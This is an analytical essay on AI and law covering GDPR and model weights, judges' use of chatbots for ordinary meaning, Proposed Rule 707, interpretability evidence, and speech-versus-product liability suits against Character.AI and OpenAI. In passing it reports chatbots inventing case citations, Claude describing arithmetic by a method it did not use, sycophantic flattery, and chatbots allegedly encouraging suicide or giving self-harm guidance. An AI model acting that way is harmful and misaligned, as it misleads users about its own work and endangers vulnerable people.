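Data protection covers facts in any wording, whereas copyright protects the wording itself. Llama 3.1 70B, which named the narrator of *Sandman Slim* but could not reproduce the text, seems to contain no copy of the novel. If the narrator were a real person, the model would contain personal data about him. Counting matching 50-token passages would miss this, along with anything else a model can reveal without quoting. Researchers can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the training data, and the Board treats this as a risk. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records,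 learning that someone's record was among them would reveal that person's diagnosis.

The thresholds can reasonably differ as well. An author loses little if a model produces a page of a novel once in a thousand attempts, because few readers would use it in place of the book, whereas a patient can suffer the full harm from one disclosure. That justifies requiring that the likelihood of extracting personal data be insignificant, while asking only whether a book is straightforward to extract. The burden of proof also differs, since a developer must document that its model is anonymous, while a copyright owner normally has to prove the copying.

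These differences concern legal classification and don't justify two accounts of how weights work. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, although training had also processed those lyrics as tokens and relations between tokens. If storage in that form ruled out personal data, it would rule out lyrics too. The Hamburg authority could still argue that relations between tokens don't "relate to" a person in the GDPR's sense, which is a question for the Court of Justice. But it would have to explain why relations that let a model reliably produce a woman's birthday from her name don't relate to her.

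## Whether a model reasons or only predicts words

In December 2025 F. Kay Behm, a federal trial judge in Michigan, fined Michael Jarrus and his mother $300 each over a court filing they had produced with ChatGPT. *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of the ruling, *Jarrus v. Governor*. A magistrate judge had already warned the pair about using AI. They objected to the warning in a document that still contained the phrase "Here's the revised Paragraph 2", evidently pasted from a chatbot. The document misrepresented three real cases because ChatGPT had greatly overstated what the courts decided in them.

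Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Behm reasoned that a person who overstates a case might have thought through how to extend it to a new situation. ChatGPT could not have done so, she wrote, because a language model "does not reason in the way a litigant must" and merely assembles a plausible sentence. Evans Legal's *Problems with "Chatbots"* shows that she quoted a magazine essay, Benjamin Riley's *Large language mistake* in The Verge, for her account of thought. Riley wrote that models imitate communication, "not the separate and distinct cognitive process of thinking and reasoning". His essay relies on neuroscience showing that people who lose their language can still reason. That is good evidence about how human brains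 separate language from reasoning, but it can't show what a program computes after training on text.

The fines did not depend on the premise that models cannot reason. The Jarruses signed a document without checking it, and they would have broken the rule in the same way if a careless person had written it. In another Michigan case from the same week, *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, a man representing himself cited dozens of misdescribed or nonexistent cases. He never admitted using AI and blamed secondary sources and editing errors. The judge suspected he had used a chatbot, but she fined him $2,900 for the unchecked citations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas likewise asked a company's lawyers to justify signing filings with defective AI citations that nobody had checked.

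The judge in *Lothamer* copied a long passage from *Seither & Cherry Quad Cities v. Oakland Automation*, an opinion Judge Behm of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in July 2025. The passage calls language models "word guessers" that are right only because "correct things are often written down in the dataset they were trained on".

### The argument from ordinary language

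Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, views language models in much the same way and trusts them more because of it. American judges often give the words of a contract or statute their ordinary meaning, the meaning ordinary speakers would give them. In 2024 Newsom proposed that judges consider asking chatbots what that meaning is.

In the Eleventh Circuit case *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a contractor claimed on an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" after a child was hurt on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Judge Newsom spent hours on dictionaries and then asked ChatGPT whether installing such a trampoline is landscaping. It answered yes, as did Google's chatbot. The answers did not affect the result, because the court ruled against Snell on the ground that he had stated in his insurance application, which Alabama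 law makes part of the policy, that he did not install playground equipment.

In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon* (2024), a robber pointed a gun at a cashier for about a minute without touching him. The sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* reports that the answers varied in wording but agreed on a common core. They described physical force, handcuffs or confinement. All three judges thought the ordinary meaning favored the robber, two of them after using dictionaries, but their court's earlier rulings required them to uphold the longer sentence. Newsom's remarks in both cases are therefore dictum, and appear in separate opinions that no other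 judge joined.

His argument can be set out in steps:

1. The ordinary meaning of a word depends on how ordinary people use it.
2. Developers train language models on an enormous range of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads.
3. Training makes a model's predictions reflect the patterns of use in that writing.
4. When someone asks a chatbot what a word ordinarily means, its answer reports those patterns.
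5. So the answer is evidence of ordinary meaning.

Legal theorists dispute the first step, but most of Newsom's critics do not. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) disputes the other steps. It lists as myths the beliefs that training texts reflect natural language use, that developers optimize chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, and that chatbots can accurately summarize their training data.

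Later training weakens the argument more than the choice of texts does, since a very large sample can be useful even if it contains too much text from Reddit. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, point out that the examples developers use to turn a model into a chatbot come from small groups of researchers and contractors, or from other models. ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" seems to come from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English. The chatbot that Newsom consulted therefore no longer simply reflected what people write online.

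Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that having "read" a lot of text does not by itself make a model an authority on what words mean. Google's scanners have also "read" millions of books, they write, and nobody asks a scanner what a word means. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because training changes a model's weights, while scanning a book does not change the scanner. But they are right that the size of the training data can only explain why a model might be a good guide to usage. Testing is needed to establish whether it is one.

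The fourth step is the weakest. The training data of a model trained on texts about gardens includes people using the word "landscaping", but also dictionaries, textbooks and forum arguments that define it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) think a chatbot's definition probably draws on what people say about words rather than how they use them. If so, Newsom was consulting something close to a blend of the dictionaries he already had.

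### Testing the answers

Newsom worried when Claude gave him two slightly different answers. He concluded that the variation was natural, because a survey of Americans would not produce identical answers either. But survey answers vary because people differ, while ten answers from one chatbot vary only because the model picks its words partly at random, so they resemble one person answering ten times.

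His test also asked only for a definition, and disputes rarely concern clear cases, such as whether planting shrubs is landscaping. Grimmelmann and colleagues put both of Newsom's *Snell* questions to GPT-3.5, and this time it answered that a trampoline is not typically landscaping. They traced the difference to chance variations in the chatbot's first answer, which became part of the text it used to produce the second. If the definition contained the phrase "ordinary meaning", the ratio of yes to no on the trampoline fell by 29.8 per cent. If its list of examples began with "such as", the ratio rose by 32.6 per cent. A fall of 29.8 per cent would only reduce a 75 per cent chance of a yes to 68 per cent, but near an even split it would change the likelier answer.

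Grimmelmann and colleagues found larger swings when they repeated, with variations, a test based on a Florida divorce. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the filing for divorce, but the wife had filed, withdrawn and filed again years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Two law professors who favor using models had put the question to one of OpenAI's models and read the probabilities directly, so that sampling played no part.

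| Model | Form of the answer | Filing favored |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 (the professors' test) | "The … filing" | Second, by more than 100 to 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | "The … filing" | First, by about 2 to 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | "The date of the … filing" | Second, by about 5 to 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice, first filing as option A | First, 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice, second filing as option A | Second, 91% |
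| Claude 3 Sonnet | Multiple choice, first filing as option A | First, 96% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Multiple choice, second filing as option A | Second, 94% |

In the multiple-choice versions, the two models agreed only because both tended to choose option A, which undermines the advice to check one chatbot against another. GPT-4 was less sensitive to the order of the options but more sensitive to names. GPT-4 Turbo chose the second filing 18 per cent of the time when Mark was paying Jennie, and 49 per cent when Jennie was paying Mark.

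More technical methods have the same weakness. Models represent words as lists of numbers, called vectors, and related words tend to have similar vectors. The two professors had compared vectors to see whether "flood" in an insurance policy covers man-made floods, a question that arose after Hurricane Katrina. The calculation requires a reference point and a way of scaling the results. Grimmelmann and colleagues tried two reasonable options for each. Of the four resulting charts, one contradicted the appeals court's reading, one supported it, one was inconclusive, and one failed the professors' own quality check.

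These are all case studies chosen by critics. Purushothama and colleagues ran a broader experiment with 15 models and 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. They asked about each scenario in nine ways, for example "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", the same question with "no or yes" at the end, and whether the model disagreed that John was covered. They also had answers to the same scenarios from more than 1,300 native English speakers from the US, about 30 for each scenario.

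Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario when asked the plain yes-or-no question. However, the models tested include very small ones that no judge would use, and one of the nine wordings is a double negative that confuses people too. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of the 138 scenarios. In the other 70, a party who knew the model could search for a wording that helped. In a separate study, Waldon and colleagues deliberately searched for such wordings and found that subtle changes in a prompt, of a kind a judge might make by accident, could reverse a chatbot's answer.

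GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With a cut-off chosen to best fit those answers, its probabilities for the plain question predicted the majority's view in 83 per cent of scenarios, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing "covered". In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and her policy covers water escaping from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored cover, but only 17 per cent of people did. Purushothama and colleagues consider an error rate of one in six disqualifying. That depends on how well a judge with a dictionary would predict the same survey, which they did not measure.

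*Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo with judges in eight Ninth Circuit cases. The model's answer on whether a text was ambiguous differed from the court's half the time. Eight cases are too few to show much, and a court's ruling on ambiguity is a poor measure of how people talk.

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable, so a 2026 model might pass. The results still refute the claim that training on a vast amount of ordinary English is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary meaning, since all of these models had that training. A judge who wants to rely on a newer model needs a test that compares that model's answers with people's, with the wording of the question fixed in advance.

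Other judges are divided. Curl and colleagues report that in *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia's highest court refused to treat ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge, while one concurring judge was hopeful about using such tools and the dissenter cited ChatGPT's answers to support his position. In August 2026, Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* was still discussing Newsom's proposal for insurance disputes. Waldon and colleagues suggest that a judge could more safely ask a chatbot for arguments the parties have overlooked and then assess them herself, since an argument can be checked on its merits whatever its source.

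### Proposed Rule 707

American courts face the same problem of reliability when a party offers a machine's output to prove a fact, and the federal judiciary's rules committees have drafted a rule to address it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may testify only if the testimony would help the judge or jury, has a sufficient basis in facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A party can now try to avoid that examination by presenting a program's output without an expert. If software estimated a car's speed from a blurred video, for example, proposed Rule 707 would let the judge admit the estimate only if it met the standards required of an expert giving the same opinion. The proposed rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

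The committees published the draft in August 2025 and took public comments until February 16, 2026. The rule is not in force and could take effect on December 1, 2027 at the earliest, because it still needs the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, followed by a period in which Congress can block it.

Under the draft, a judge would ask how often a program is right on problems like the one at hand, which experiments can answer, and would not have to decide whether it reasons, understands or guesses. But the rule would not cover Newsom's experiments, because the rules of evidence govern how parties prove facts, and a judge interpreting a legal text is deciding a question of law. A judge's private session with a chatbot might therefore not face a test that the parties' machine evidence would have to pass. Scher argues that existing ethics rules may already forbid such sessions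 as *ex parte* communications, meaning a judge's contacts with outsiders about a case without the parties present.

### What "only predicts words" can mean

The phrase "predicts words" can describe how developers train a model, how the model generates text, what it computes while generating it, or what it can do. Behm's rulings and Newsom's opinions switch between these meanings, and each involves different evidence.

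Word prediction describes only the first and longest stage of training. Developers of recent models then have them attempt problems with checkable answers and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Behm's statement in *Seither* that models "are not designed to answer questions factually" was therefore too broad even in 2025. The same training weakens Newsom's argument, because it makes a model's output less representative of ordinary speech.

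A language model does generate text by predicting words, but this describes only how the text comes out. A person typing a proof also enters it one character at a time. Each token a model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write out intermediate steps and use them. Developers rely on this to improve accuracy on hard problems.

Researchers have a harder time establishing whether a model's internal computation amounts to anything like inference, because they have to interpret billions of numbers. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The researchers found an internal representation of Texas partway through the computation, and when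 they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had only memorized a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", the replacement would not have changed its answer to Sacramento. The model had combined two facts, which is a small piece of reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word.

The same research also gives judges a reason for caution. The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. This explanation came from texts about addition and did not match the computation. The researchers could satisfactorily explain the model's computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody can yet use such methods to audit the reasoning behind a legal brief.

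Some critics think no such evidence could matter. In *The Dead Law Theory*, Catanzaro argues that models manipulate symbols without access to their meaning, so legal interpretation by computer is a category error, however reliable it becomes. This is an objection to calling a model an interpreter, but it has less force against using one as evidence, since a dictionary doesn't understand its entries either.

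The sceptical view of what models can do no longer holds. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed on his blog that month. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of the question whether P equals NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined much like the determinant of a matrix. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Nobody had found the answer before, so the models cannot have been right because it was written down in their training data, as the "word guessers" passage would have it.

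Some models now reason, if "reasoning" means producing long chains of valid inference about new problems. The proofs don't establish whether models reason as people do or with any awareness of it, and courts seldom need to decide that. None of this makes Behm wrong about the filing in front of her, which came from an ordinary ChatGPT subscription in 2025 and was plainly unreliable.

### Signatures and verdicts

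A mathematician can accept the VP ≠ VNP proofs without trusting the company or the model behind them because a program called Lean checks the proofs. No such program exists for court judgments. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that people accept a judge's written reasons partly because writing them used to require working through the law. A chatbot can produce equally persuasive text without that work, so persuasive writing is no longer evidence that anyone did it.

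In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated on GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal by a defendant convicted of aiding war crimes. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether the precedent favored upholding the conviction. The judges tended to favor the sympathetic defendant and to discount the precedent. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, much as law students had done in an earlier run.

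GPT-4o did better than the judges at applying the rules. Posner and Saran do not conclude that it was the better judge, because legal scholars have long disagreed about whether good judging includes departing from a rule that produces a harsh result, and one simulated appeal can't resolve that disagreement. A more capable model would more consistently follow whichever standard its developers had trained into it, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Curl and colleagues object that the choice would pass to private companies, which can change a model at any time. They cite xAI's Grok 3, which was briefly instructed to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

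A defender of machine judging can reply that human judges also have hidden influences, as the experiment showed, and that nobody can test a judge on ten thousand variations of the same case. This is a strong argument for testing models, and perhaps for letting parties agree to use one in small disputes they could not afford to litigate. It doesn't justify making a losing party accept a verdict from a program whose stated reasons may not be what produced the result.

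Signing a brief raises a simpler problem. Rule 11 makes the signer responsible for having checked the arguments, and the signer can be fined, as the Jarruses were. A better model might never misstate a case, which would make the checking quicker, but the signer would still have to do it.

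## Whether a chatbot is a speaker or a product

A person who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, even if a chatbot wrote it, but nobody signs a chatbot's replies in a private conversation. When relatives believe that such replies led to a death and sue the company, the judge has to decide whether the company supplied speech, a product or a service.

If a chatbot's replies are speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects them. A legislature that restricts speech because of its content normally needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. Since 1964 the Supreme Court has also applied the amendment to private damages suits. Courts make exceptions for a few categories of speech, such as fraud, threats and incitement to imminent lawless action.

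If a chatbot is a product, its maker is strictly liable for defects. The injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. For design defects, though, many US states ask whether the maker could have adopted a safer design at reasonable cost, and the evidence for that is much like evidence of carelessness. If the chatbot is a service, the company owes its users reasonable care, and the injured person must show what a careful company would have done differently.

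Both labels can fit a chatbot. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their product liability claim because the ideas in a book are not a product, although its paper and binding are. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as instruments, and suggested that malfunctioning software might also be a product. A chatbot is software, but its function is to produce sentences, which convey ideas as a book does.

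### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months using Character.AI, an app where users chat with characters generated by a language model. One of the characters he talked to was Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. The chatbot told him to stay faithful to her, and when he asked what would happen if he came home to her right away, it urged him to come. Moments later he died by suicide.

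His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, along with its two founders and Google, where the technology began. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando assumed for the purpose of the ruling that Garcia's allegations were true and let most of her claims proceed.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. According to Courthouse News, it cited failed suits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. The company argued that users have a right to receive its chatbot's replies, rather than claiming the replies as its own expression. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks this choice let the company avoid saying who had published the replies, leaving it free to deny being the publisher in a defamation suit.

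Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't convinced that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the app to video games, which the Supreme Court has protected, but she said they needed to explain the similarity, not just assert it. She concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

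Many accounts of the case omit that the judge's ruling on speech was provisional. She declined to decide in the company's favor, but she did not rule that chatbot output isn't speech. Courthouse News reported that she had said language models are not speech. Tech Justice Law, an organization that represented the family, credits her in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* with concluding that the replies lacked the human intent that speech requires. Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, correctly reported that she had rejected the free-speech argument "at least for now".

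Conway's ruling that Character.AI was a product was also partial. She noted that courts disagree about whether virtual platforms are products, and held that Character.AI was one as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia alleged that the app lacked age checks and ways to report a problem, among other defects.

The judge also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the maker of a component, the model inside the app. Goldman fears that any company that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they build. The ruling is narrower, because Garcia alleged that Google "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. A company that only offers a model for download could argue that it did not.

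The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, and Conway refused on July 15, 2025, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026). The parties then settled before a jury heard the evidence or an appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### Separating the design from the ideas

Goldman sees no real line between an app and its ideas, since nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He adds that an app's design is itself expression, and that a missing age check can't be a defect because the Constitution forbids the government to require one. That last point was too strong, because a month after he wrote, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). Whether a state can require the same of a chatbot remains open.

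For at least some software features, the line between speech and product is clearer than Goldman allows. An age check runs before any conversation starts, and a lawyer can show that it is missing without quoting the chatbot's replies. The same goes for ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details from earlier chats and uses them in later ones. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) objects that OpenAI turned this feature on by default. The stored details sit outside the model's weights, and a jury could judge the decision to turn memory on by default as it would judge a decision about any other setting.

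A habit of flattering users is harder to classify. Developers can produce one by accident when they train a model on people's rankings of answers, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. The habit is then in the model's weights, but it shows up only in what the chatbot tells people. An expert could still measure it across thousands of conversations without objecting to any particular opinion. If a plaintiff complains only that the chatbot took a bleak view of life, the claim is about an idea rather than a design.

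### The argument that the First Amendment protects the replies

Conway remarked in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights. Goldman and the free-speech organization FIRE both objected that nobody had said otherwise. Any protection has to come from the rights of a company or a human being. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) relies on the developer and the user. The argument from the developer's rights has four steps:

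1. The First Amendment protects choices about what to publish and what to leave out. The Supreme Court has applied this to newspapers, to parades and, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), to social media feeds.
2. A developer makes similar choices when it selects training texts, corrects sample answers and adds filters.
3. The chatbot's replies carry out those choices.
4. So a court that makes the developer pay for a reply burdens the developer's expression.

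The third step is the weak one. Nobody at the company chooses the chatbot's words, and the developer may have trained the model to avoid the reply that caused the harm. FIRE cites *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, in which an Illinois judge protected a video game because its algorithms produced "words and images its human creators intended". That reasoning fits a game designer, but not a company whose chatbot has broken the company's own rules, because the company would be claiming as its message something it had tried to prevent.

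Justice Amy Coney Barrett addressed this gap in her *Moody* concurrence. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to delete certain posts, she reasoned, the algorithm implements their choice. If they "hand the reins" to an AI tool and ask it to remove whatever is hateful, the First Amendment implications might be different. Conway found this reasoning instructive. FIRE objects that Barrett spoke only for herself and reached no conclusion. It also argues that humans are still choosing, because developers teach a model what to count as hateful.

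FIRE's reply works for choices that a developer has made. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A state law that required OpenAI to rewrite the spec in the governor's favor would interfere with decisions that people at the company made and wrote down. FIRE's reply does not clearly extend to chatbot output that nobody at OpenAI wanted or foresaw.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson put more weight on the rights of users. Users speak with a chatbot's help, for instance when they publish a leaflet that it drafted, and they also receive what it writes. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, builds his case mainly on the right to receive:

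1. People have a right to receive information and ideas, even from a source that has no rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law under which Americans had to tell the post office that they wanted foreign political propaganda before it would deliver any.
2. A chatbot's replies contain information and ideas.
3. So a government that dictates those replies violates the users' rights, whoever or whatever composed them.

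A critic can answer that people wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*. The case protects listeners from a government that dislikes a foreign author, and it doesn't settle what happens when there is no author. But the consequences of denying all protection favor Barthold. FIRE asks whether a government could then order every chatbot to leave out the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, or forbid chatbots to criticize officials. A judge who had held that output is never speech would have trouble explaining why the government couldn't do so.

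The right to receive speech is a much better defence against censorship than against a claim for compensation. In *Garcia*, the listener's mother sued, and the company invoked his right to receive the messages that she said had led to his death. Goldman thinks the output was plainly speech, but admits to being extremely uncomfortable with that argument.

FIRE answers that American courts have refused for decades to hold broadcasters, publishers and musicians liable for the effect of their ideas on an audience. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a Florida court rejected a claim that years of television violence had led a boy to commit violence. But a broadcast is the same for everyone, while Character.AI composed its replies for the boy using it, in response to what he had just written. FIRE doesn't think this difference matters, because literature has always been interactive, and compares the app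 to a conversation with an actor dressed as a *Game of Thrones* character.

The comparison to an actor is a good one, but it doesn't clearly help the company. Courts have not treated privately encouraging someone to commit suicide as automatically protected speech. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide as too broad, but upheld the ban on assisting it. So even if a judge accepts that a chatbot's replies are speech, the company may still lose.

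### The argument that nobody is speaking

Peter Salib, a law professor, took the opposite side from Volokh, Lemley and Henderson in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Garcia's lawyers made a similar argument, which depends on intention:

1. The First Amendment protects expression by people.
2. Expression requires someone who intends to convey a message.
3. A language model has no intentions, and no person intends the particular message that it produces.
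4. So the reply is nobody's speech, and legislators can regulate it as they regulate the workings of other machines.

Character Technologies disputed the second premise. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes the company's argument that the replies were "pure speech" and that the court therefore did not have to look for an intended message. The company had a point, because judges developed the intent test for conduct such as burning a flag, where it is less clear than it usually is with words whether anything is being expressed. Goldman therefore thinks a court may ask who is speaking but can't sensibly deny that strings of words are speech.

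Producing words isn't enough to make a chatbot a speaker. If a navigation device tells a driver to turn left onto a collapsed bridge, a judge would probably treat the instruction as a product defect, much as courts have treated errors in aeronautical charts. How closely a chatbot's reply resembles that instruction depends on what the user asked for.

The third premise combines a claim about models with a claim about people. Garcia's lawyers called chatbots "machines without sentience or cognition". Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (2026) relies on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described a language model as stitching together linguistic forms "without any reference to meaning". Later evidence doesn't fit that description well. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse and found that it picked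 out possible rhyme words before starting a line, then wrote the line to end on one of them.

Planning a rhyme does not show that a model means anything by a poem. Salib's legal argument does not need to settle that question, because it rests on a claim about people, that a developer who builds a system able to produce almost any sentence has not thereby expressed any of them. This is persuasive for the developer but weaker for the user, who may have asked for the message, edited it and signed it.

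A law clinic at the University of Colorado, TLPC, filed a brief for Garcia that drew a parallel with copyright, which American law denies to works without a human author. The parallel is imperfect because copyright rewards authors, while the First Amendment also protects readers. For example, the government can't ban *Hamlet* even though nobody owns the copyright in its text.

The clinic also argued that a judge needs facts to decide these questions, and that a motion to dismiss comes too early for the judge to have them. This argument comes closer than the clinic's others to what Conway did. If the case had continued, the lawyers could have obtained the instructions behind the Daenerys character, the guidelines for the people who rated the model's answers, and any tests of how the model responded to users who mentioned suicide. A judge could then have determined how much of the message anyone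 at the company had chosen.

### The suits over ChatGPT

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Victims' families and at least one survivor have since sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, prepare. One survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

OpenAI first asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow responded that the company could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In October 2026 OpenAI challenged three of the suits together. It argued that a chatbot's maker isn't liable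 when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT, in Law360's words, "can't be considered a product" (*OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

OpenAI's position is stronger here than Character Technologies' was. If ChatGPT gave the gunman only facts that he could have found in a library, the claim resembles the one over the mushroom encyclopedia, except that the chain of events also includes a deliberate crime by someone else. The plaintiffs have a better argument about what the conversations revealed, because OpenAI, unlike the publisher of a library book, runs automated checks on its users' messages and can read them. Whether the company could have known that he was planning an attack depends on the logs, which a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has not seen.

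The families in these cases may not need a court to call the chatbot a product. In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the plaintiffs won even though the court had been unwilling to extend product liability law to social media. The post still argues that California should treat platform features as products, which would spare future plaintiffs from having to prove carelessness.

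On February 3, 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped suits that users and families had brought against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so that one judge could manage them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve suits. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The proceeding's name does not determine whether ChatGPT is a product. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, the court had not yet resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

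One federal case has produced a ruling, though not on whether a chatbot is a speaker or a product. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the case to wait for the state courts, but Seeborg found too little overlap between the federal and state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

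### The suits by nine states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's lawyers call ChatGPT OpenAI's "primary consumer product" in one paragraph of the complaint and say it provides "an online service" in the next. The distinction doesn't affect most of their claims, because Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act covers both goods and services, but it may decide the strict liability claim. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten counts, including strict liability, negligence, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation.

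The deception claims mostly avoid the dispute over speech. Florida accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable enough to help run a 2,000-acre farm, without disclosing in those advertisements that it can make things up. People at OpenAI wrote the advertisements, so the court doesn't have to decide whether a machine can intend a message, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. To win, the state must show that the advertisements misled people. It can use ChatGPT's answers to users as evidence that the promises were false.

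Florida relies on some doubtful technical premises. Its lawyers allege that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to improve constantly by learning from its conversations. But the weights don't change while someone is chatting, and the memory feature only adds stored notes to the text that the model processes. OpenAI's default privacy setting does allow it to train later versions on conversations. The difference between stored notes and training matters for the remedy, because a company can delete a note about a child at once but can't cleanly remove the child's data from trained weights. Florida's requests include a court order barring OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

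On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. The same outside lawyers had worked on the complaints, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in them. The main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The states also cite some models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent, a complaint that state lawyers had already made about social media.

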